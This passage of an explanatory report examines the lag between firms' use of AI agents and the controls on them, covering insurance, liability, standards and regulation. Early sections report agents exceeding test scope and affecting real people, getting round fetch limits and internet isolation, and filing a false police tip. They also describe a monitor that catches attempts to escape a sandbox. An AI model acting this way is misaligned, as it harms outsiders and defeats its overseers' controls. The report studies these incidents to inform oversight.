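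In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, chose not to block internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute asked a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. Internet access was standard in the Institute's tests of this kind at the time, but the Institute has since ended the practice.

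Anthropic has also built a control that works during a run instead of afterwards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

| Incident | Control that failed | Missing or ineffective? | Could it have been in place in time? |
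|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Block on submitting forms | Missing | Yes, with a technical setting |
| False police tip | Monitoring of the agent's actions | Too slow | Probably, though it takes people or software to read the records |
| Link-shortening | Limits in the tool that fetches pages | Present but ineffective | Only if the developer had foreseen the other route |
| Four intrusions | Isolation from the internet | Present but ineffective | Yes, with a check of the setup |
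| UK test | Isolation from the internet | Missing by choice | Yes |
| Amla's refund agent | Cap on refunds, and an alert on unusual numbers | Missing or ineffective | Probably, though Amla gives few details |

None of these organizations had to redesign its work before it could add the control. Monitoring comes closest to an exception, because a company has to read far more records than people can manage and then decide who acts on them. The other controls failed because someone left a gap in the instructions, trusted a setup without testing it, or accepted the risk. Firms can make these ordinary mistakes however long they have used a technology.

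Anthropic's experience could understate or overstate the problem at other firms. Anthropic has more staff who understand AI than almost any company that uses agents, so a delay of months there suggests others would take longer. But it also runs many tests designed to push models to their limits, sometimes with safeguards off, so its agents have many more chances to go wrong than a shop's refund agent does.

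A failure like the January intrusion, which Anthropic didn't detect until August, would be the hardest for ordinary firms to detect. Anthropic could search for it because it had kept the transcripts. In EMA's survey, just over 46% of firms couldn't easily produce a complete record of what one agent had done in the past 30 days. If an agent at one of those firms had broken into another company's system in January, the firm would have had little to search in August, and the incident would be missing from every survey.

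## Does slow redesign also hold back risky uses, and will the lag be shorter this time?

Slow redesign does hold back some risky uses of AI agents, mainly in work where regulators or lawsuits make mistakes expensive. It has much less effect when employees bring in agents themselves or a supplier adds one to software the firm already has. The redesign lag will probably be shorter than it was for electric motors, since agents need no new buildings and can do some of the redesign themselves. The lag in setting controls may not shrink as much, because people still have to decide what agents may do, and the models keep changing.

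### The argument that slow change protects

A firm that takes ten years to reorganize around agents may also take ten years to trust them with anything important, and missing controls would matter less in the meantime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so.

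"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, adoption by individual people or firms, and diffusion, which includes the changes to organizations and laws that wide use requires. A better model speeds up only the first stage. Since AI helps or harms people only when somebody uses it, harm should spread only as fast as the later stages allow.

Those stages are slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, because developers have to learn from real use and can't allow many failures. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of road testing had to be safe enough to justify a larger one. Regulators slow high-stakes uses further. Firms also have their own reason to be careful, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

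As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what a person will do, such as commit a crime, to help decide how to treat that person. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Safety may be the reason, but simple methods also cost little and often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are a short list of facts about each person.

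Another example is a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing, partly because the data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alerts. Doctors in one emergency department were as careful as the essay would predict. They tried the tool, never used it to direct care and eventually dropped it, according to Medicine@Brown. But other hospitals let the alerts reach doctors before anyone had found the flaw, so the example supports the opposite view almost as well.

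Health care should be a good test, because mistakes there are serious and regulators are strict. According to City Journal, the number of AI applications approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rose from roughly 40 to more than 1,200 in ten years. That is a doubling about every two years, but an approved tool may have few users, and most of the approved tools help doctors read scans.

Much medical software falls outside the FDA's authority, including administrative software, wellness apps and many tools that support doctors' decisions (Stanford Medicine, 2025). In January 2026 the agency relaxed its requirements for decision-support tools, according to *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026). Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) describes gaps in how health systems track and monitor the AI tools they use. The essay relies on required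 approval to slow risky uses, but this works for only some medical AI, and regulators can loosen the requirements.

### What its authors have added

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the claim that AI is already spreading fast in risky work. A survey found that most American doctors use AI, but much of that use is mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

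Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that new AI features reach everyone at once, whereas people who took up the internet in the 1990s had several years to learn to use it while computers were expensive and connections slow. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organizations still take time to change.

In the guide, their economic argument is that better models won't remove the obstacles to diffusion. Their safety argument is separate, and is mainly that firms can control AI with familiar methods, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. So even they don't expect slow diffusion to make AI safe without controls. Only about a third of the firms in EMA's survey limited their agents to the access they needed.

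Slow adoption gives even less protection against deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization to change. A firm that has barely started using agents may still face attackers who use them every day.

Their largest caveat, stated in the guide, is that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI improves itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, made the same exception in July. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the pace. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake.

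Critics have attacked the essay's comparison of AI with older technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier inventions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI may adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to reorganize jobs around older machines. It concludes that the essay depends on a prediction that AI won't quickly become general and capable enough to break the pattern, and on people choosing not to give up human oversight for speed. The company that doubled its code changes moved toward giving up oversight for speed when it let many more of those changes bypass human review.

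### Is it better to wait?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. They find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up, because society learns about the risks over time. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose.

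In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a technology too quickly when they don't bear all the damage it causes. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that a tax alone doesn't correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest combining a tax with rules that keep the technology in low-risk sectors at first.

Gans (2024) asks the same question but looks more closely at how people learn about AI's harms. If they learn mainly by using AI, waiting teaches them little, and faster adoption can be better for society, especially if firms can reverse their decision to adopt.

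Suppose an agent would earn a shop $4,000 a month but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that costs $50,000 a month. On average, the shop loses $1,000 a month by using it. If news from elsewhere will reveal any flaw after a year and the shop's own use would reveal nothing, the shop should wait, which saves an average of $12,000. If a flaw appears only in use, and always within a month, the shop should start now. It loses an average of $1,000 in the first month, then either stops using the agent or earns $4,000 a month, for an average of $3,600 a month.

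This changes if the harm is permanent. If the flaw would cost $2.5 million in its first month, the expected loss is $250,000, more than the roughly $216,000 the agent would earn on average in five years.

Learning by use also works only if the shop notices the flaw. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its models' intrusions, and nearly half the firms in EMA's survey couldn't easily produce the records needed for such a search. Those firms would learn little from using agents, so even someone who favors fast adoption has a reason to want logs and monitoring first.

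### How use can outrun the firm

Slow redesign protects a firm only if it slows the growth of agents' activity at least as much as it slows the controls. In the exposure formula, the share of activity left uncovered depends on the control lag relative to the time in which agents' activity doubles. If both take twice as long, that share stays the same, though total activity is smaller.

Employees can break that link because an office worker can connect an agent to a work mailbox in minutes, whereas a factory hand couldn't install an electric motor without the owner's money. OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves, began as one developer's weekend project in November 2025. By the end of January it had more than 150,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub, according to daveshap's *The Depressing Reality of AI Adoption*. Stars measure interest more than use, and many of the people who starred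 it have probably never connected it to an employer's systems. But Okta's survey suggests that using unapproved tools at work is common.

Shadow AI reaches careful professions too. City Journal reports that an unknown number of nurses, doctors and hospital managers use chatbots for records, e-mail and other administrative work. Most of this is probably harmless, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say. A worker can't give an agent more access than the worker has, but office workers often have a great deal of access.

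Built-in controls limit risky uses only if the agent comes from a company that maintains them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, warns that once open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are good enough for such agents, no company will be able to control the agents through its platform. A firm could still block an unknown agent from its own systems.

Agents can also reach a firm through its software suppliers. A factory owner had to choose to buy a motor, but a software company can add an agent to a program in an ordinary update. The program already holds the firm's data and may have permission to change it. Nobody has to approve a purchase, which is when many firms do their security review. The delays that AvePoint and EMA found in official projects would not apply to these agents unless the firm also reviews updates.

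Competition can also push a firm to move before it is ready. Second Thoughts argues that nimble startups, or companies that ignore rules as Uber did with taxi laws, may outcompete more careful firms. Beck, in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, argues that slow adoption protects a group because a few early users can find a hidden problem before everyone has committed. But as his title indicates, Shopify's managers expect employees to use AI routinely, which gives cautious employees less room to wait.

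Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such races have been extremely common, in steamboats, mining and meatpacking among other industries, but they think the market can also reward caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and leads, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its unit. This is a small sample, though, and car crashes are easy to see. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product and companies have done less about safety. Office agents may be closer to social media in this respect, since none of the organizations that Claude broke into during Anthropic's tests had noticed.

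The protective argument is also based on how much work agents do, but the damage an attacker can cause depends on what the agents can access. Firms often grant access to a whole system because that is easier than working out what each task needs. If the shop's agent reads 20 orders a day but has permission to read all 200,000 customer records, someone who takes it over can copy every record, however little the shop uses it. Even abandoned pilots, which do no work, can be a risk because they may still hold passwords.

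Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had not seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks. In EY's December 2026 survey, 41% of organizations let agents make or approve material decisions, which suggests that we can no longer safely assume adoption in such tasks is slow. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as material, so a company that uses one agent to approve small invoices could have said yes. Still, the figure is far too high to come only from firms that have finished reorganizing.

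### Rebuilding without new buildings

Unlike a factory switching from steam to electricity, a firm that rents an AI agent doesn't have to scrap a working plant before it can reorganize, and the agent can do some of the reorganizing itself. Researchers disagree about how much this will shorten the lag. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts the view that very capable systems will solve their own deployment problems with the view that liability, regulation and organizational change will delay deployment however capable the systems are.

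Software provides the best evidence for the first view. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Claude did the work under one engineer's supervision. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* by Engineer's Codex (November 2026) reports a larger rewrite, in which GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of it, with a team's backing and an AI bill of about $120,000, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team one or two years.

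Limiting each agent's access becomes much easier if a firm can replace old software that allows only full access within months. A rewrite that once took two years and now takes three and a half months is about seven times faster.

People can't check the result that fast. Someone reading 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours, or eight months of full-time work, to read 535,000 lines once. In an 11-day project, automatic tests and other software must do most of the checking. That can work well for a port, since the new program can be tested against the old one.

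A refund department has no comparable way to check a new procedure. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Redesigning work is mostly open-ended. An agent could read a year of refund records and draft rules about which claims need human review, but a manager would have to decide whether the rules were fair and tell the clerks that their jobs had changed.

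Agents can still shorten the lag in putting controls in place. They can compare a firm's list of agents with its login records, draft narrower permissions, and read logs that no person has time to read, as Claude did in Anthropic's search for further intrusions. People must still handle the parts of a control that depend on authority, such as appointing an owner who can stop a profitable agent.

Some institutions may not speed up at all. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious. The obstacles to modernizing it are coordination and procedure, which faster programming doesn't remove.

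### Controls that go out of date

A safety guard that fitted an electric motor kept working because the motor changed little over ten years, but an AI agent can change whenever its supplier updates the model. Stanford Medicine notes that a generative model can change daily and a sepsis-prediction algorithm weekly, so the tool being tested may have changed by the end of a clinical trial.

Suppose a firm designs a control for its current agent. The control takes *L* months to build, and changes in the agent make the control obsolete *T* months after the design began. The control then works for a fraction 1 − *L*/*T* of those *T* months, and never works if *L* is at least *T*.

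| Time to build the control | Obsolete after 12 months | Obsolete after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Works 92% of the time | 83% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |

*T* may be shrinking. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for a recent report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely in large part because AI was helping with the research. If *T*, the life of a control, shrinks in proportion, the firm moves from the middle column to the right-hand one, and a control that takes six months to finish is obsolete the day it is done.

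The estimate covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster models also don't force firms to change faster. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities as saying that a technology that can speed up its own improvement doesn't thereby speed up its own adoption. A firm may keep an older model, though usually only until the supplier withdraws it.

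Some controls also go out of date faster than others. A payment cap rarely needs updating, but review rules soon do, because they depend on where the agent tends to fail. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, described in the review of forecasts, consultants using GPT-4 did better on tasks within its abilities and substantially worse on tasks outside them. Each new model changes which tasks fall within its abilities. A rule that sends last year's hard cases to a person may therefore waste reviewers' time on work the agent now does well and miss work that managers have given it since.

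### Agents are spreading faster than motors did

Electric motors rose from under 5% of factory drive in 1899 to 25% in 1909, so their share doubled about every four years. The table compares that pace with two current measures. The last column gives the longest control lag that would keep the uncovered share at or below a fifth.

| What grew | Doubling time | Uncovered with a 12-month lag | Lag that leaves a fifth uncovered |
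|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of factory drive, 1899–1909 | 52 months | 15% | 17 months |
| Large companies scaling agents, 2025–26 | 18 months | 37% | 6 months |
| ChatGPT output of existing business customers, 2025–26 | 4.5 months | 84% | 6 weeks |

The rows measure different things, since the first is a share of power, the second counts companies, and the third is mostly chat. Total factory power was also growing, so the number of motors rose faster than their share of power. Even so, a firm today probably has at most about a third as long to install controls as a factory owner had, and less if its agents' work grows as fast as ChatGPT output has.

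Even the slower growth of electric motors didn't protect everyone. National rules for workers on electrical equipment came only after motors' share of factory drive had more than quadrupled. Fifteen years was enough time to write the rules sooner, but nobody with the power to do it had a strong reason to.

### Firms with nothing to replace

New firms can adopt a new layout without waiting for an old one to wear out. Nearly all the North Carolina cotton mills that opened after 1915 started with electricity, and a company founded in 2026 can arrange its work around agents from the start. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* reports that many of the best AI startups earn more than $1 million in revenue per employee and use agents instead of staff for work such as legal, recruiting and sales. Sequoia invests in startups and is describing the most successful ones, so most new firms probably earn less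 per employee and rely less on agents.

Such a firm has almost no redesign lag, so it is a useful test of whether the two lags move together. In some ways it can add controls faster than an older company, because it has no shared logins left over from old software, few departments to persuade, and founders who may know every agent. It can also give each agent narrow access before the agent starts work, when the limits can't disrupt existing work.

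But a firm with $20 million in revenue and 20 employees is unlikely to have anyone whose main job is safety. It may also have too few people to have one person approve a payment and another send it. Between the world wars, small manufacturers cut injuries less than large ones did, partly because they couldn't afford safety departments. An agent at a small firm can do less damage, unless the firm sells software that thousands of other companies use.

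Workers may carry habits from these firms to new employers. Wang and colleagues estimate that the productivity gains from hiring other firms' AI workers are two to three times larger than those from hiring traditional IT workers, after allowing for the size of the workforce. If the flat, experimental companies that supplied the most valuable workers also ran agents without much checking, the people they trained could take that habit with them.

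A new firm without a second person to act as a check may have to rely on someone outside it. For example, a bank can hold any payment over a set amount until the founder confirms it by phone, regardless of which agent requested it or which model that agent was using.

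## What closed such gaps before, and does it exist for AI agents?

Insurers, liability laws, shared codes and safer machines helped shorten the control lag in factories, and each has a counterpart for AI agents. Most of these counterparts are new, voluntary or limited to a few uses. The firmest in late 2026 is the rule that a business is responsible for its promises to customers, whether made by a clerk or by software. Insurers moved first in 1881, but this time more of them have prepared to exclude AI from their policies than to set conditions for covering it.

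| What shortened the lag in industry | Counterpart for agents | Position in late 2026 | What would make it bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire insurers' conditions | Policies that depend on a firm's controls | A few new products | Customers that insist on insured agents |
| Employers' liability for injuries | Liability for what an agent does | Clear for promises to customers, unsettled for harm to strangers | Rulings that a missing control is negligence |
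| A single electrical code | Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Several, all voluntary | Insurers, courts or laws that rely on one |
| Inspectors | Auditors and testers | Many firms, few accredited | Auditors who lose money when they are wrong |
| Workplace safety laws | Duties on firms that use AI | Mostly for high-risk uses, and delayed | A firm start date and officials who check |
| Couplers that also sped up work | Controls that help a firm sell or use agents | Emerging | Buyers that ask for proof |
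| Safer motors from the makers | Built-in controls | Available for most quick controls | Defaults that a firm must deliberately change |

### Insurance that never mentioned AI

Until recently, a firm whose AI made an expensive mistake could often claim on its ordinary insurance, because the policies didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was still silent in March 2026. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for agents and gains if firms worry about gaps in their cover.

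Silent cover doesn't improve safety, because an insurer that doesn't know it is insuring an agent can't charge for the risk or set conditions. In a survey of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but a much smaller share of firms in Deloitte's survey rated their own governance of agents as mature.

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for any injury, property damage or advertising wrong "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* explains that a builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it. By the end of July 2026 insurers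 had filed 4,078 state-level exclusions, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 were in force.

An insurer may file a form and never use it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes many filings as tools that insurers keep in reserve. Carrier Management (2026) reports that even a man who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. An insurer that excludes too much may lose customers to one that doesn't.

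Big "I" estimates that regulators have approved just over 41% of exclusions, while Trout and colleagues put the share at more than 80%. The difference is probably due to timing. Regulators had rejected under 1% of the filings behind the lower figure, so most of the unapproved ones were presumably still pending.

The exclusions matter less to the refund shop than you would expect from these numbers. General liability insurance pays mainly for injuries and property damage, and a wrong refund causes neither. The shop would more likely claim on its cyber or professional liability policy, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) finds that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their wording rather than excluding AI.

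Even so, a cyber policy usually expects a security event, such as a break-in. An agent can lose money without any intruder, using access that the firm deliberately gave it. Some insurers may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed is not a cyber loss. Losses from Amla's refund agent, which grew more generous after a good review, could go uncovered for this reason.

An exclusion returns the loss to the firm, which ought to make the firm more careful, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Large construction companies employ risk managers to follow such filings, but Rosanes notes that at a small one the job falls to the broker. An insurer that excludes AI also has no reason to ask about the firm's agents. The fire insurers of 1881, by contrast, kept covering mills with electric light and sent surveyors to inspect the wires.

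### Policies that ask about controls

A few newer insurance policies explicitly cover AI agents, and some depend on how the firm controls those agents. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched one for small and medium-sized American businesses (Bacudo 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It pays when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. In one of Cowbell's examples, an accounts-payable agent misreads which invoices a person has approved and pays some of them twice. A supplier then goes into liquidation, and part of the money is never recovered.

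Cowbell assesses how well an applicant can observe its AI tools, how much the tools may do on their own and how the business governs them. These criteria are looser than the wiring requirements that New York's underwriters issued. Cowbell also sells the policy on a non-admitted basis, which means state regulators do not approve its wording.

A start-up called Harbor says it goes further, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). It says it finds and registers every agent a company runs, checks each decision against the company's rules and blocks those that break them. It also says it measures the risk again whenever an agent's model, tools or data change, then insures what remains. This would deal with controls that go out of date, since Harbor has its own money at stake if they do. But Harbor announced this only in October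 2026, and no record of its claims exists yet.

AIUC ties insurance to a certificate, AIUC-1. To earn it, an agent must undergo more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other hostile tests, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to get a policy on this basis. The policy covers what the company's agents do after customers deploy them.

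Such conditions are not yet normal. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* (Andrews) quotes an industry member who could not confirm that AI governance is a standard criterion for cover, though he had seen insurers begin to ask for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients and for logs and audits of AI output. The new stand-alone policies pay at most $50 million, and Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much.

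Insurance would constrain firms if they couldn't do business without it. A large customer could refuse to buy from a supplier with uninsured agents, much as airlines can't lease aircraft without cover. Insurers could also exclude AI by default and restore cover for uses that a firm discloses and can audit, a split that Big "I" reports some analysts expect. The disclosure would resemble the 1881 application form, and a firm with no register of its agents would struggle to complete it.

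### Does insurance make firms careful?

Insurance can also make firms careless, because someone else pays. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes how a supplier whose insurer pays for everything has less reason to invest in safety, and how an insured customer may give agents riskier work.

Suppose the shop's agent has a 10% yearly chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and a control that costs $2,000 a year would cut the chance to 2%. The control reduces average losses by $4,000 a year, so an uninsured shop should buy it. A shop with full cover at a flat premium gains nothing from it. If the shop pays a quarter of any loss, the control saves it $1,000 a year, which is less than the control costs. The control is worth buying only if the shop bears at least half of any loss or gets at least $2,000 a year off its premium.

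Insurers can set such terms, but they often don't. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. He expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. For small risks and harm to a company's own customers, market pressure and liability already encourage some safety. His case study is the developers of the most powerful models, but by the same reasoning, insurance would do less to prevent wrong refunds than to prevent an agent from breaking into strangers' systems.

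Agents also lack two things that made fires insurable. Insurers had more than a decade to learn about bad wiring, but the length of task an agent can finish alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. A fire in one mill also seldom spread to a mill in another town, whereas three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

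Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. The shop would then be covered for losses from its own badly set cap but not for losses from a fault in the model, and to claim, it would need logs showing which one caused the loss. Many firms in EMA's survey couldn't easily produce such records, so the exclusion could improve logging more than any logging rule has.

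The best reply to the doubters comes from anesthesia. Malpractice insurers and American anesthesiologists pooled confidential records of claims and worked out which practices prevented deaths, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and drugs must have contributed, but insurers did learn from losses and reward safer practice. The project took roughly two decades and depended on rivals sharing data, whereas Trout and colleagues expect insurers to guard their data by default.

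### Who pays when an agent causes harm

A firm is usually responsible for promises its software makes. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger about a refund rule that didn't exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The chatbot only gave information, but the tribunal's reasoning should apply even more strongly to an agent that issues the refund itself.

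Under the long-established law of agency, a principal is bound by what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a human agent also owes the principal duties such as loyalty and care, and that software cannot owe such duties. The law has to place them on someone else, most obviously the firm that deploys the agent. American model legislation has accepted contracts made by electronic agents since 1999.

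The law on harm to strangers is less settled. Under American common law, liability usually depends on negligence, and courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If narrowing an agent's access costs $1,000 a year and would remove a 5% chance of a leak that costs customers $50,000, the expected harm is $2,500, and a firm that didn't narrow access was probably negligent. Firms will also find it harder to claim they couldn't have foreseen the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers ought to know about such risks because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published.

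The injured party still has to find out who was responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats this as the larger failure, because harm done by an agent often can't be traced to a person or company. People also don't sue over intrusions they never notice, like those during Anthropic's tests.

AI lawsuits are multiplying, but few concern missing controls. Trout and colleagues count about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025, up 140% in a year. According to Carrier Management, most AI litigation has been about intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to shareholders. A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, is suing Google because its AI search summary falsely named the company as a defendant in a lawsuit. The case is undecided, but it could show how far AI makers are liable for their systems' errors.

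A no-fault liability rule for AI agents would be the closest equivalent to workers' compensation. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to hold principals strictly liable for their AI agents, as employers are for employees, and to hold developers and deployers jointly liable when both are involved. The European Commission, by contrast, announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed directive on AI liability.

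*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues against placing all liability on the deployer, because making the deployer pay for harm that nobody could practicably have prevented deters nothing. It suggests that capable agents should act through a special kind of limited-liability company, so that every agent has an identifiable owner and some assets to pay for harm it causes. One reply is that liability affects how much a firm uses a technology as well as how carefully, so a firm that pays for unpreventable errors still has a reason to keep agents away from work where those errors are expensive.

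Limited liability also weakens the incentive in the firms that need it most. A company with $1 million in assets whose agent does $10 million of damage can pay for at most a tenth of the damage. For a start-up with 20 employees and thousands of business customers, compulsory insurance would matter more than a stricter fault rule.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that companies deploying agents on their platforms would benefit from clearer rules and from protection against liability when agents make mistakes. Unconditional protection would remove one of the few existing pressures on firms to deploy agents carefully. Requiring firms to meet a recognized standard to qualify for protection would add to that pressure, provided the standard is good.

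### Standards that nobody has to follow

Factory owners had one national electrical code by 1897, but firms that use AI agents can choose among at least four sets of rules. The differences are easiest to see in what each set requires about AI that makes things up.

| Standard | Issued by | Certificate? | On AI that makes things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | International standards bodies | Yes | The firm must define and document its own checks |
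| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency | No | Recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI (2025) | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group | Yes | A general control on checking output |
| AIUC-1 (2025) | AIUC | Yes | Prescribes safeguards, and the agent must pass outside tests |

The comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that AIUC wrote the last of the four. ISO/IEC 42001 suits any organization and rarely needs revising because it mostly covers how a firm manages AI. A firm can meet many of its requirements with documents. EY's September survey showed that a company can have a policy without being able to detect unauthorized agents, so a count of certificates would be a poor measure of how many firms control their agents.

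NIST's framework may matter more in American courts, even though nobody can be certified against it. In cybersecurity cases, courts have preferred NIST's free guidance to the equivalent international standard, and Trout and colleagues expect the same for AI. In early 2026, NIST also started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain sell assurance services for AI, and few if any are accredited by the national body that vets such firms. An auditor has little reason to be strict if the client pays its fee and it loses nothing when the client's agent later fails. The Factory Mutuals' surveyors had more reason to be strict because they worked for the insurers that covered the fire losses.

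Electrical standards became binding gradually. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test equipment. In practice, insurers came to require its mark, then shops and wholesale buyers did too, and legally binding codes later began to require tested products. Governments didn't have to write the technical rules themselves. A similar path for agents would start with insurers or large customers agreeing on one standard, which they haven't done.

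The usual objection to early standards is that they freeze early practice. Underwriters Laboratories studied a device that cuts the current when a wire starts to arc, issued a standard in 1996, and saw the device enter the national code in 1999. Four years was quick for wiring, but an agent's abilities might change ten times over in that period, and a rule that required a person to check every action would soon do more harm than good. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, which keeps it current but means firms must keep adjusting to comply. A more durable approach is to leave unchanged the requirements that age slowly, such as separate identities, payment caps and logs that an agent can't edit, and to update only the tests.

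### What the law requires of firms that use AI

The EU's AI Act divides duties between those who make AI systems and those who use them, whom it calls deployers. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it appears dangerous. The refund agent needs similar controls, but it is probably not high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list covers uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan.

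These duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and in 2026 the EU amended the Act to delay them. The stated reason was that the technical standards firms would need weren't ready. Agents will have spread much further by then, so the delay lengthens the control lag at firms that were waiting for the law.

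American AI law is incomplete and varies by state. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that set duties for firms using AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans certain deliberate abuses of AI and offers a defense to firms that follow NIST's guidance. The defense gives firms a reason to adopt the guidance, though a firm whose agent makes unintended mistakes wouldn't have broken the law anyway. The main federal proposals of 2026 cover companies that develop the most powerful models, but not firms that deploy agents.

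Opponents say such duties cost money and slow down useful technology. The cost is real for small firms, which can't spread a compliance officer's salary over many agents. It is less clear that controls slow adoption, since about 60% of business leaders in one survey said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. Rules that made agents more trustworthy could lead those firms to adopt AI faster.

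AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of American output over ten years depends on insurers building trust in AI. It took the International Monetary Fund's forecast that AI will add 5.4% to output, or about $1.97 trillion, and scaled it by a score for how ready the country's institutions are. The $200 billion comes from raising that score from 0.71 to 0.79. The calculation assumes that insurers can raise the score that far, which is in doubt.

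Legal duties also need enforcement, and most of the early factory commissions lacked the staff for it. An official would learn more by comparing a firm's list of AI agents with its login records than by reading its policy documents.

### What a supplier can and can't build in

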